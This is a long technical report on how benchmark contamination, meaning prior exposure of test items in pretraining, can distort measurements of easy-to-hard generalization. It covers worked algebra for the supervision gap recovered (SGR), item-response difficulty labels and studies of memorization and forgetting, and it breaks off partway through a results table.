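# Benchmark Contamination in Tests of Easy-to-Hard Generalization

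## What easy-to-hard experiments claim, and why prior exposure matters

Easy-to-hard generalization is a model's performance on hard test problems after supervision only on easier ones. In the usual experiment, researchers take a language model already trained on a very large body of text, give it easy problems with correct answers, and score it on harder problems of the same general kind. A high score suggests that people could train a model on work they can check and rely on it for work they cannot. Benchmark contamination threatens that inference. If the earlier training text contained the hard problems or their solutions, a high score may show only that the model has retained them.

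Language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, a long first stage in which developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text largely from the web. This produces a base model. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter stage in which developers adjust the base model on a smaller set of examples, for a particular task or for following instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with reference answers. A model has had exposure to a test problem if its earlier training data included the problem, the answer, the solution or an equivalent of any of these. Contamination is exposure that can raise the model's score on the benchmark. Exposure to the bare text of a question may not make a model any better at answering it, in which case the exposure is not contamination.

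### Training on what people can check

Developers steer current models largely by having people rate their outputs and using training to reinforce the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably say whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of giving a model a good training signal when people find it hard to assess whether its outputs are correct.

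A more ordinary version of the problem is that expert labels are expensive and often wrong. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point out that even people who have a doctorate or are working towards one can be wrong up to 40% of the time on sufficiently specialized physics questions. A training set of such questions would be expensive, and a model trained on it would learn from many wrong answers.

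Researchers can try to improve the supervision itself, for instance by breaking a task into parts that a person can judge, or by having two AI systems debate an answer in front of a human. They can also train on a related task that is easier to supervise and trust the result to carry over. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the British government's AI Security Institute treat these two approaches as the leading candidates for training AI agents on research tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed. They use "scalable oversight" only for improved supervision, while Hase and colleagues use it for the whole problem. Easy-to-hard experiments test whether training carries over from easier tasks to harder ones. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ask whether people can supervise a model only on easier tasks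 and still have it excel at harder ones.

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues study a related question, weak-to-strong generalization. A small model labels the training problems, making some errors, and a larger model learns from those labels. In the easy-to-hard setting, the labels are reliable but the training problems are too easy.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that relying on generalization is problematic because researchers cannot measure it directly on tasks where nobody can evaluate performance. Experimenters therefore substitute problems that are hard relative to the training set but whose answers they know.

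### The standard experiment

Hase and colleagues set out the design in the form that this literature generally takes as its reference point. It runs as follows.

1. The experimenters choose a pretrained model and a benchmark whose problems carry some measure of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps in the solution.
2. They divide the problems into easy and hard, usually leaving out a middle band, and keep part of the hard set for testing.
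3. They train the model on easy problems with their answers and measure its accuracy on the hard test problems.
4. They measure the accuracy of the same model on hard test problems with no training examples at all. This is the zero-shot baseline.
5. They train another copy of the model on hard problems with their answers, using the same number of examples, and measure its accuracy on hard test problems too. This copy serves as the upper point of comparison.

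Hase and colleagues use "training" loosely to cover three procedures. The first is in-context learning, in which the experimenter puts a few solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The second fits a simple classifier to the model's internal activations, and the third is a light form of fine-tuning that updates a small number of added parameters. Their main results come from in-context learning with about ten examples, which is very little material for learning anything new.

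Definitions of "hard" also vary. Hase and colleagues used six human measures of difficulty and one based on model performance, and found that the measures agreed only weakly. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked problems only by how well thousands of language models did on them, and found little relation between that ranking and human ideas of difficulty. Prior exposure complicates this kind of ranking, because a problem that many models had memorized would count as easy even if it was hard to solve from scratch.

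Other studies apply the same design to different material. Sun and colleagues use competition mathematics problems with five difficulty levels, treating the lower three as easy and the upper two as hard. Some of their training runs include the hard questions without the answers. *MetaLint* (2025) applies the design to code linting, the automatic checking of source code for bad practices. It uses synthetic examples of easily detected practices for training and a hand-curated set of harder ones for testing. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on three-step planning problems and tested on five-step ones.

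To condense the three accuracies into one number, Hase and colleagues define the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard test items after training on easy data (Easy), after training on hard data (Hard), or with no training examples (Unsupervised). Suppose a test has 200 hard questions. The model answers 80 correctly (40%) with no training examples, 110 (55%) after easy training, and 120 (60%) after hard training. Easy training adds 15 percentage points and hard training adds 20, so SGR is 15/20, or 0.75. SGR is 1 if easy data improves accuracy as much as hard data does, and 0 if easy data doesn't improve it at all. Hase and colleagues report values mostly between 0.7 and 1.

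SGR is a ratio of two gains, so it does not show how high the scores are. Accuracies of 90%, 93% and 94% also give 0.75, but on a 200-question test the gap between no training and hard training would be only eight questions. The ratio can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. Sun and colleagues chose not to use it because some of their models did better after training on easy problems alone than after training on problems of every level, and an SGR above 1 is awkward to interpret.

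Burns and colleagues use a similar ratio, the performance gap recovered, but their lower point is the score of the weak model that supplied the labels. Hase and colleagues preferred the strong model's zero-shot score because a strong model with no supervision may already do far better than a supervised weak model. In that case, the weak model's score would be a poor baseline.

### Why the hard problems already have answers

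Scoring a hard test requires correct answers, which someone must already have worked out. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that this restricted them to datasets that people had reliably labelled, and that their results may not extend to cases such as unsolved scientific questions. Their hardest questions are in college-level science and mathematics, which school pupils and many adults would find difficult but a specialist can answer.

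People tend to publish solutions to problems they have solved. Solutions to exam and competition problems appear in textbooks, on teaching sites and in forum threads, and benchmark makers often put all their questions and answers online for others to use. All four datasets in the study by Hase and colleagues are publicly available. Developers build pretraining corpora from the same web, so a model may already have been trained on the known answers that make the experiment possible.

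Experimenters choose the easy training set, but they seldom choose the pretraining data, and for many models they cannot inspect it. Saying that a model had supervision only on easy problems therefore describes only the last stage of its training. If the pretraining corpus contained the hard questions and their answers, the model also received supervision on hard problems, only earlier and without anyone recording it. The zero-shot baseline and the copy trained on hard data start from the same pretrained model, so they share the same exposure.

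### New skill, elicitation and recall

If a model trains on arithmetic word problems with two or three steps and then solves one with eight, it could have arrived at the right answer in at least three ways.

The model may have gained a new skill. In that case, the base model could not carry a calculation through eight steps, and training on short problems taught it a procedure that extends to long ones.

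In elicitation, by contrast, the base model has already learned to chain calculations together from the large amount of mathematics in its pretraining data, but it does not reliably do so when given only a question. The easy examples get it to use that ability.

The last possibility is recall, where the pretraining data contained this eight-step problem and its answer, and the model reproduces the answer or enough of the published solution to reach it. The easy examples then only need to prompt the model to answer in the expected form.

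A single benchmark score can mix all three, in proportions that differ from item to item. The three are also not perfectly distinct. A model that applies a method it learned from the published solution to a different problem has generalized in the ordinary sense. But if its pretraining data contained the test problem with the names and wording changed, solving it is much closer to recall.

Hase and colleagues suggest that easy data elicits knowledge and skills already latent in the pretrained model, and that this depends little on how hard the data is. They explicitly do not conclude that they are teaching models entirely new skills. The small number of examples supports that caution, but it does not distinguish elicitation from recall, because ten solved examples could equally well be enough to make a model produce answers it had stored.

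They also tested whether the examples teach only the format of the task. They prompted the models with trivially simple questions in the correct format and found that accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples in the prompt, so format is not the whole explanation. This control is weaker evidence against recall, because a substantive example might also elicit stored answers more readily than a trivial one.

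Elicitation would be enough for scalable oversight. Burns and colleagues make this point about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They think a model able to write complicated code should already have some representation of whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to draw out an existing capability rather than teach a new one. A model can apply a skill, whether new or elicited, to a problem it has never encountered. It cannot recall a solution to a problem nobody has solved, because no corpus contains one, so a score that came from retrieving published solutions gives no reason to expect success on such problems. A model with good recall may still be valuable as a reference, including to someone who cannot personally check an answer that experts have published. But the case for easy-to-hard training rests on problems whose answers nobody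 has already checked.

### What the experimenters warned

In their limitations section, Hase and colleagues state that they could not verify that the test questions were absent from the training data of the open models they used. They therefore could not be certain that the models were generalizing from easy to hard problems rather than repeating memorized answers to the hard ones. They add that this concern affects all research on open-source language models, even those with public training data, because finding test items in a pretraining corpus is itself an unsolved problem. They ask later researchers for test sets that are private or were collected after the model's pretraining data ended. One of their own results supports the concern about memorization, since they note that Qwen-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, appears to have been trained on one of the four datasets, including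 worked reasoning.

Burns and colleagues raise a broader concern, which they call "pretraining leakage". They say that many of their tasks may have appeared in pretraining at least indirectly, through questions on online forums or slight reframings of the task, and they think it highly likely that the data included simple science questions similar to those in one of their benchmarks. Pretraining text contains many examples of people performing such tasks well. It would contain no comparable examples of a future model's superhuman abilities, so those abilities may be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues therefore say that their results could be "overly optimistic". They also conjecture, but have not tested, that leakage inflates results from prompting more than results from fine-tuning. If they are right, this is directly relevant to the main results of Hase and colleagues, which depend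 on examples in a prompt.

A private test set would address one of these warnings but leave much of the other unaddressed. Newly written college physics questions cannot have been in the pretraining data, so a model cannot recall their answers. But the data will still have included people's answers to thousands of similar questions. One experiment by Burns and colleagues avoided this problem because it used image models pretrained without classification labels, and the stronger model again outperformed its weak supervisor. However, that experiment concerned faulty labels and did not restrict training to easy cases.

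In 2025, Kordi and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about easy-to-hard transfer, but they too could not guarantee that their evaluation questions were absent from pretraining. They suggest that comparing results across difficulty levels, rather than absolute scores, can help with this problem, but that only test sets collected after the pretraining cutoffs of all evaluated models would eliminate it.

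## How exposure changes the measured transfer

Kordi and colleagues expect exposure to affect comparisons between scores less than the scores themselves. The versions of the model in an easy-to-hard experiment share the same exposure, so any advantage from it might cancel when the experimenter subtracts one score from another. Whether it cancels depends on how the added training affects the model's recall, as some simple algebra shows. The derivation is this report's own, and its numbers are illustrative, not measured.

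### A hard test set in two parts

Suppose that the model has had exposure to a fraction f of the hard test items and that the rest are clean. On the clean items its accuracy is u with no training examples, e after easy training and h after hard training. On the exposed items the corresponding accuracies are u′, e′ and h′. An experimenter who cannot tell the two groups apart sees only the blend:

Unsupervised = (1 − f)u + fu′

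Easy = (1 − f)e + fe′

Hard = (1 − f)h + fh′

Since SGR divides the gain from easy training by the gain from hard training, the measured value is

SGR = [(1 − f)(e − u) + f(e′ − u′)] / [(1 − f)(h − u) + f(h′ − u′)]

Now write S for the SGR on clean items alone, (e − u)/(h − u), and S′ for the SGR on exposed items alone, (e′ − u′)/(h′ − u′). Replacing e − u with S(h − u), and e′ − u′ with S′(h′ − u′), gives

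SGR = (1 − w)S + wS′, where w = f(h′ − u′) / [(1 − f)(h − u) + f(h′ − u′)]

The measured SGR is therefore an average of the clean and exposed SGRs, weighted by each group's share of the total supervision gap (the gain from hard training). A small group of items can dominate the average if hard training raises accuracy on it a lot. The error from exposure is w(S′ − S), which is zero if the two SGRs are equal. The error is also zero if neither kind of training changes accuracy on the exposed items, because S′ is then undefined but those items add nothing to either gain.

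Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, ran an experiment with this kind of split. They randomly divided a test set in half, put one half into the pretraining corpus with its labels, and kept the other half out. They then fine-tuned the model on a labelled training set and compared its accuracy on the two halves. Repeating this with an easy and a hard training set would yield all six accuracies.

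The algebra assumes that exposure to some items does not change accuracy on the others. This was roughly true in *Hubble* (2025), a study of models pretrained with planted test items. The models gained little or nothing on unseen items from the same benchmarks, and on one benchmark they got worse. A later experiment on reinforcement learning, described below, found some spillover.

### When the model recalls the exposed items

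Suppose the clean accuracies are u = 0.30, e = 0.36 and h = 0.42, so the clean SGR is 50%, and suppose one hard item in five is exposed. The measured SGR then depends on when the model can use what it has stored.

| When recall occurs | u′, e′, h′ | Unsupervised | Easy | Hard | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exposed items | none | 30.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% | 50% |
| Under every condition | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 42.0% | 46.8% | 51.6% | 50% |
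| After any training | 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 32.0% | 46.8% | 51.6% | 76% |
| After hard training only | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 32.0% | 38.8% | 51.6% | 35% |

If the model recalls the exposed items under every condition, all three accuracies rise by about 10 points or more and SGR stays at 50%. Comparing conditions therefore helps in this case, but only as a ratio, because the plain differences shrink. The gain from easy training falls from 6 points to 4.8 and the gain from hard training from 12 to 9.6, since neither kind of training can improve accuracy on the fifth of the items that the model already recalls. Kordi and colleagues report plain gains over the zero-shot score. If a model already recalled 80% of a hard group of problems before any fine-tuning, a true gain of 6 points on the clean problems would be measured as 1.2 points on the whole group. Such exposure would make easy-to-hard transfer look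 weaker than it is.

Suppose instead that the model has stored the answers but seldom produces them until it has had some training on the task, easy or hard. Easy training then recovers the whole supervision gap on the exposed items, so S′ is 100%. That gap is 50 points, compared with 12 on the clean items, so the exposed items get just over half of the weight in SGR even though they are only one fifth of the test set. SGR rises to about 76%, although transfer to unseen problems has not changed.

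Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) found evidence that post-training can bring out recall in this way, though the effect was much smaller than in the table. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, they continued the pretraining of four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. Early in the run they inserted five copies of the test sets of GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks), and they trained clean copies of the models for comparison. By the end of the run, the contaminated models had almost no consistent lead over the clean ones. They then trained both groups further on the benchmarks' training problems, which contained no test items. After this training, the contaminated models led by more than 2 percentage points in nearly every comparison, and by 4 points for one of the smallest models.

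In that experiment every test item was exposed, so f was 1. If we take the clean accuracies used above and add 4 points to exposed accuracy after either kind of training, SGR rises from 50% to 62.5% when the whole test set is exposed, and to about 53% when a fifth of it is. However, Kocyigit and Yildirim trained on the full range of training problems, so their results cannot show whether training on easy problems alone would have brought out the leaked answers. Their reinforcement learning runs also complicate the two-part split, because the contaminated models gained on related benchmarks as well as on the leaked ones. One of the two related benchmarks consists of edited GSM8K problems, so it is not wholly separate from the leaked material, but the other is an independent set of programming tasks.

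Hard training might instead help models recall memorized answers that they wouldn't recall after easy training. Hard examples often come from the same source as the hard test items, and shared notation or phrasing could act as a cue. In the table, this lowers SGR to about 35%. The same effect could contribute to a result in Hase and colleagues, who tested models on college science questions after giving them school science questions from a different benchmark. SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. The natural explanation is that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty grows, and nothing in the experiment contradicts it. But third-grade questions also resemble college questions less, and if that makes them a poorer cue for memorized answers, it would lower SGR too.

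### When training erases recall

Further training can also weaken what a model has memorized. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models, with at most 344 million parameters, on text containing from zero to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They then fine-tuned the models on the MATH training set. With fewer than ten copies in pretraining, fine-tuning lowered the loss on the test solutions, meaning that the models assigned them higher probability. At ten copies it made no difference, and above ten it raised the loss. Fine-tuning usually lowered the loss on altered problems absent from their training data, so the models were learning something general even as their memorization of the test set weakened.

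A change in loss does not always change accuracy, but if accuracy on exposed items also fell, the supervision gap on those items would be negative. The weight w would then be negative too, and the measured SGR could lie outside the range between the clean and exposed values. For example, if u′ = 0.9, e′ = 0.8 and h′ = 0.6, with a fifth of the items exposed as before, the three measured accuracies are 42.0%, 44.8% and 45.6%. The measured SGR is then 78%, although it is 50% on the clean items and 33% on the exposed ones. Easy training appears almost as good as hard training because hard training reduced recall of the exposed items more.

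Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Kocyigit's contamination entered during continued pretraining, whereas theirs was present from the start. The two experiments also used different benchmarks, doses and measures. Both used much smaller models than the 70-billion-parameter model behind the main results of Hase and colleagues, so they don't establish which pattern to expect in that model. An experimenter who finds exposed items therefore cannot assume that the published SGR is too high.

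### Accuracy and SGR answer different questions

Accuracy after easy training estimates how often the model will be right on hard items, whereas SGR compares two kinds of supervision. Exposure can distort one measure without affecting the other. In the table, recall under every condition raises accuracy after easy training from 36% to 46.8% but leaves SGR correct. Recall that occurs only after hard training raises accuracy by less than 3 points but lowers SGR by 15 points.

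Xiao and Cheng (2026) also distinguish the size of scores from the ranking of models in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. If all the models have memorized a benchmark to a similar degree, their scores rise together and the ranking holds. They compared 47 public models on the original and reworded versions of four benchmarks and found almost the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.997. However, SGR can change even when the ranking does not. In every row of the table, the untrained model comes last and the model trained on hard data comes first, yet SGR ranges from 35% to 76%.

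Xiao and Cheng borrow the term differential item functioning from educational testing, where it means that an item is easier for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability. They apply it to models that have memorized an item and models that have not. In an easy-to-hard experiment, the groups are the three versions of a single model. All three have the same exposure, but an item that only one version can recall still functions differently for that version, so starting from a shared base model does not cancel the bias.

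Comparing SGR across base models is also difficult because f can vary widely between them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of whether base models, after answering one benchmark question, go on to write out others that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80.1% of the GSM8K test problems exactly, with their reference answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 0.8%. ERNIE's exposure also varied by benchmark. It wrote out 34.6% of the main set of GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, and none of a 500-problem selection from MATH.

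The same study recomputes each score with every written-out item marked wrong, which lowers ERNIE's GSM8K result from 91.21% to 17.21%. In the notation above, the lower figure is (1 − f) times the accuracy on the remaining items. It is a floor, because it assumes that the model would have failed every problem it had memorized. Dividing 17.21 by the 19.9% of items that ERNIE did not write out gives an accuracy of about 86% on those items, against about 92% on the ones it did. But 86% may overestimate clean accuracy, because the test counted only exact matches and the model may have seen some of the remaining items too. The two calculations leave a wide range, from about 17% to 86%, for ERNIE's score on a clean version of the test.

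### The fall in accuracy with difficulty

Researchers often plot accuracy against difficulty and read a gentle slope as a sign that a model handles harder problems well. Exposure flattens this slope. If a model scores *a* on clean items and *r* on exposed ones at a given difficulty, and a fraction *f* of the items are exposed, exposure raises its accuracy there by *f*(*r* − *a*). This gain is larger for hard items because *a* is lower.

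For example, a model might have a clean accuracy of 80% on easy items and 40% on hard ones, and get 90% of exposed items right at either level. If a fifth of the items at both levels are exposed, the scores are 82% and 50%, and the drop shrinks from 40 points to 32. If 5% of easy items and 30% of hard items are exposed, the scores are 80.5% and 55%, a drop of 25.5 points. Reversing those shares leaves the drop at about 40 points, since easy items have little room to rise. Unequal exposure therefore flattens the curve most when the hard items are more exposed.

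Exposure differs between groups of questions. *Llemma*, which introduced a language model for mathematics, counted overlap with the model's training data separately for each level of difficulty. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that questions from student exams were online more often than those written by crowdworkers or generated by models. Many were on flashcard and tutoring sites. An experimenter who takes easy questions from one source and hard questions from another may therefore introduce a difference in exposure as well as difficulty.

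In an experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, models with little contamination scored lower on problems with longer reference solutions, length being a common proxy for difficulty. Solution length had almost no effect on the scores of heavily contaminated models that generated text with little randomness. These models had seen the test set hundreds of times or more, far more than an accidental leak need involve. In the data of Hase and colleagues, accuracy fell as items got harder on every measure they used, so any exposure their models had was not enough to hide the difference between easy and hard items.

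### Difficulty labels taken from models' own answers

All of this treats the hard set as fixed, but exposure also shifts a ranking based on models' answers. To produce theirs, Kordi and colleagues use the simplest form of item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty β, and assumes that

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

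The fitting procedure uses only a record of right and wrong answers. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 2 and every model in a group has an ability of 0. If none of the models has seen the item, about 12% answer correctly. If half have memorized it and get it right 90% of the time, overall accuracy is about 51%, which corresponds to a difficulty of roughly 0. If all of them have memorized it, the estimated difficulty drops to about −2.2, and the hard item is labeled easy.

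The loss-based measure in Hase and colleagues has the same weakness. It averages the probability that models assign to the correct answer after fine-tuning on increasing amounts of data, and a memorized answer will have a high probability at every amount.

Some versions of item response theory include a guessing factor, the chance that even a very weak test-taker gets an item right. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2023) simulated contamination by placing some items and their answers in the model's prompt, and the estimated guessing factors for those items rose well above those for the other items. An answer in the prompt is much easier to use than one seen in pretraining, so the effect of pretraining contamination may differ in size. The item response model that Kordi and colleagues use has no guessing factor, so the whole effect appears in the difficulty estimate.

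Such mislabelling affects both the training and test data in an easy-to-hard experiment. Hard problems that many models have memorized move out of the hard group, which may leave a cleaner hard test than human labels would. They also move into the easy group, so a model trained on "easy" data receives some hard supervision. Kordi and colleagues checked their labels on newer models that were not used in the estimates, and accuracy fell from the easiest group to the hardest, as expected. But if the newer models had memorized many of the same public problems, the labels would pass this check even with those problems mislabelled.

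The evidence on how much this happens in practice is only indirect. Balepur and colleagues found that on MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, ten models averaged 85% on items that appeared online and 75% on the rest. On eight of the study's 12 benchmarks, however, the models were slightly less accurate on the online items. Even on MMLU, the gap need not come from memorization, since questions that circulate as study aids may be easier.

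*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compares difficulty estimates for MMLU from 99 early models with estimates from 606 more recent ones. The two sets correlated at 0.83. Measurement error alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.97. Difficulty labels therefore shifted somewhat between generations, possibly in part because of exposure, but most of the ordering held. Items that both generations had memorized would look easy in both sets, so the correlation would not reveal them.

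## What kinds of exposure raise scores, and by how much

A model can be exposed to a test item in several ways, and some should help it much more than others. One example of a test item is "What remainder does 7^100 leave when divided by 13?", whose answer is 9.

| Exposure | What the training data contain | What could help on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | The question, word for word | Familiar wording |
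| Statement and final answer | The question, followed by "9" | The answer, without a method |
| Full solution | The question, with working that reduces the exponent from 100 to 4 | The answer and the method |
| Semantic duplicate | "If 13 children share 7^100 sweets equally, how many sweets remain?", with working | The same answer and method in other words |
| Similar problems from the same source | Hundreds of other remainder problems from the same competition | Practice with the type of problem and its format |

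Exposure to the problem statement alone should help least, although the experiments described below don't test it on its own. Exposure to the final answer without a method could be enough on a test that scores only final answers, but it would be useless if the numbers in the problem changed.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that models can also be exposed less directly, through fragments of solutions, records of discussions and text distilled from other models that remain in the training data after a developer has removed the original questions.

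### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer and colleagues planted copies of MATH, including full solutions, in pretraining data. They trained a separate model for each combination of size, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and number of copies. Software checked whether each final answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. Models this small solve almost no competition problems they haven't seen, so nearly all of a high score is recall. Scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models with ten copies or fewer, but jumped to near the maximum at around 100. The same number of copies raised scores more in larger models.

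This recall depended on the exact text. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, scores fell to 0.04% or less, however many copies the models had trained on.

The loss on the test solutions responded to much smaller doses. To compare a leak with additional computing power, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted this curve for each number of copies R:

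L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

Here L is the loss, C is the computation used in pretraining, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. C₀ and α describe how quickly the loss approaches that limit. For the clean corpus, E was 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of less than 3% for each token of the reference solutions. With 316 copies, E was 0.035, or about 97% per token. Almost every model trained on even a single copy had a lower loss than the clean corpus would give with unlimited computation. But the clean-corpus limit is extrapolated from five small models. A lower loss also does not mean more correct answers, since models trained on a single copy still solved almost nothing.

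A few copies have a much larger effect on multiple-choice tests. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven such benchmarks into pretraining data between 4 and 144 times each, and compared accuracy on them with accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions. One of their models had 350 million parameters and trained on 7 billion tokens, almost the same as the largest model in the MATH experiment. Four copies raised its accuracy by 11 percentage points, 12 copies by 25 and 144 copies by 51.

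The test format probably explains much of this difference. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to give the correct option a higher probability than a few alternatives, so even weak memorization can change its answer. To write out a memorized solution, it has to produce tens or hundreds of tokens without going wrong. Hase and colleagues used multiple-choice science questions for some of their tests, so although ten copies of MATH appeared harmless, that is only weak evidence that contamination did not raise their scores.

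### Why a leak can matter in one training run and vanish in another

Bordt and colleagues found that leaked test questions raise scores more in larger models and less in models trained on more text. With 7 billion training tokens, four copies of the leaked questions raised accuracy by 5 points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion.

They measured the amount of training text in multiples of the "Chinchilla" ratio, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. An earlier study had recommended that ratio for making the best use of a fixed computing budget. At twice the ratio, 12 copies raised the small model's accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times the ratio, they found no clear difference. The effect did not fade when model size and text grew together at the Chinchilla ratio, with four copies raising accuracy by about 16 points at both 774 million and 1.6 billion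 parameters.

The cause was forgetting. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted the leaked questions early and then continued training on fresh text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of further training, the model did no better on leaked questions than on others, even when it had trained on the leaked ones 144 times. When they instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, forgetting levelled off while the model still had some advantage on leaked questions. Copies spread evenly through training also had a stronger effect than copies clustered near the end.

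They repeated the test on a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Four copies of four benchmarks raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. Continuing pretraining for 13% of the remaining run removed 87% of that gain, but an advantage of about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose that leakage can have a large or negligible effect because memorization depends on a model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorizing the test set would reduce the overall training loss). They therefore measure the dose as the benchmark's share of all training tokens rather than as a number of copies. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up 2% of the 6.9 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the MATH experiment. The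 same 100 copies would make up about 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, the size Bordt and colleagues cite for Llama 3 70B.

The MATH experiment fits this account. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained for up to 16 times longer on fresh text, loss on the test solutions fell for lightly contaminated models and rose for heavily contaminated ones. The effect reversed at 32 copies for the model with 34 million parameters and at one copy for the model with 93 million. They conclude that larger models lose the advantage of contamination more readily. Another possibility is that the larger model had memorized more from a single copy and so had more to forget.

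The share of training tokens that come from a test does not by itself predict how much scores rise. Four copies of the multiple-choice questions made up only about 0.013% of the training text for the 774-million-parameter model, yet they raised its accuracy by 16 points. Ten copies of MATH made up 0.2% of the text for a model half that size and barely changed its score. The effect of a given share may therefore depend on the kind of test.

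### How long solutions limit recall

A model can reproduce a memorized solution only if it gets every token right. If it assigns each correct token a probability of 99%, it has a 37% chance of reproducing a 100-token solution and a 2% chance of reproducing a 400-token one. At 99.9% per token, the chances are 90% and 67%.

In practice, the probabilities change along the way, because each further token gives the model more of the memorized text to continue from. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t usually followed

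L_t ≈ E + A · t^(−α)

where E is now the level towards which the loss falls as the solution goes on. If E is clearly above zero, the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If α is greater than 1, the losses shrink so fast that their sum stays finite, and the model can reproduce even very long solutions with a fixed chance of success. This last pattern appeared only at high contamination.

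Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so a memorized token only has to be more probable than any other. At temperature 1, the model draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and a single wrong token can ruin the solution. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with ten copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. In the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

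Hard problems tend to have long solutions, which gives them some protection from word-for-word recall. But most mathematics tests score only the final answer, so a model that has memorized "9" from an answer key does not need to reproduce any working. A capable model might also remember one useful step and work out the rest. The small models in the MATH experiment failed on reworded problems, but they had almost no mathematical ability to combine with a remembered step. A larger model might do better after the same exposure.

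Forgetting is equally hard to extrapolate to large models. A model with 70 billion parameters, the size Hase and colleagues used for their main results, would need 7 trillion training tokens to reach five times the Chinchilla ratio. Bordt and colleagues estimated forgetting in large training runs from weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. This shrinking makes the direct effect of early updates fade, and their small model forgot faster than that fading alone would predict. Their calculation suggests that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. It does not suggest that a model would forget test data leaked near the end of training.

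Bordt and colleagues also cite an estimate from Llama 3's developers, based on overlapping text, that contamination might have added up to 8 points on one benchmark and 14 on another. The overlapping questions may also have been easier, but the estimate doesn't support the idea that large training runs remove the effect of all contamination.

### The same problem in other words

Removing exact copies of a test problem can leave rewritten versions in place. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for these in Olmo 3's public training data. They counted a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. Their definition includes more general problems and items that supply the key insight. For example, the corpus contained a different program for the same task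 as an MBPP problem that asks for a function to flatten a nested list.

The researchers searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They used embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together) to find likely matches for each test problem, then had a language model judge which were duplicates. All the MBPP problems had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the competitive programming problems from CodeForces.

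False positives could greatly inflate the CodeForces figure. With 100 candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted just 1.4% of them, independently, would report a duplicate for 76% of problems even if none existed. In a comparison with human labels, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, although a second model then rechecked the accepted pairs. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates. For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate in 28% of cases. Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because the judge also missed some real duplicates and most of the pretraining data was not searched.

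Duplicates were more common for easier CodeForces problems, which is the pattern that does least to flatten the fall in accuracy with difficulty.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the step-by-step reasoning for the training examples. The ranges below cover different ways of generating the duplicates.

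| Benchmark | Before | Training material | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
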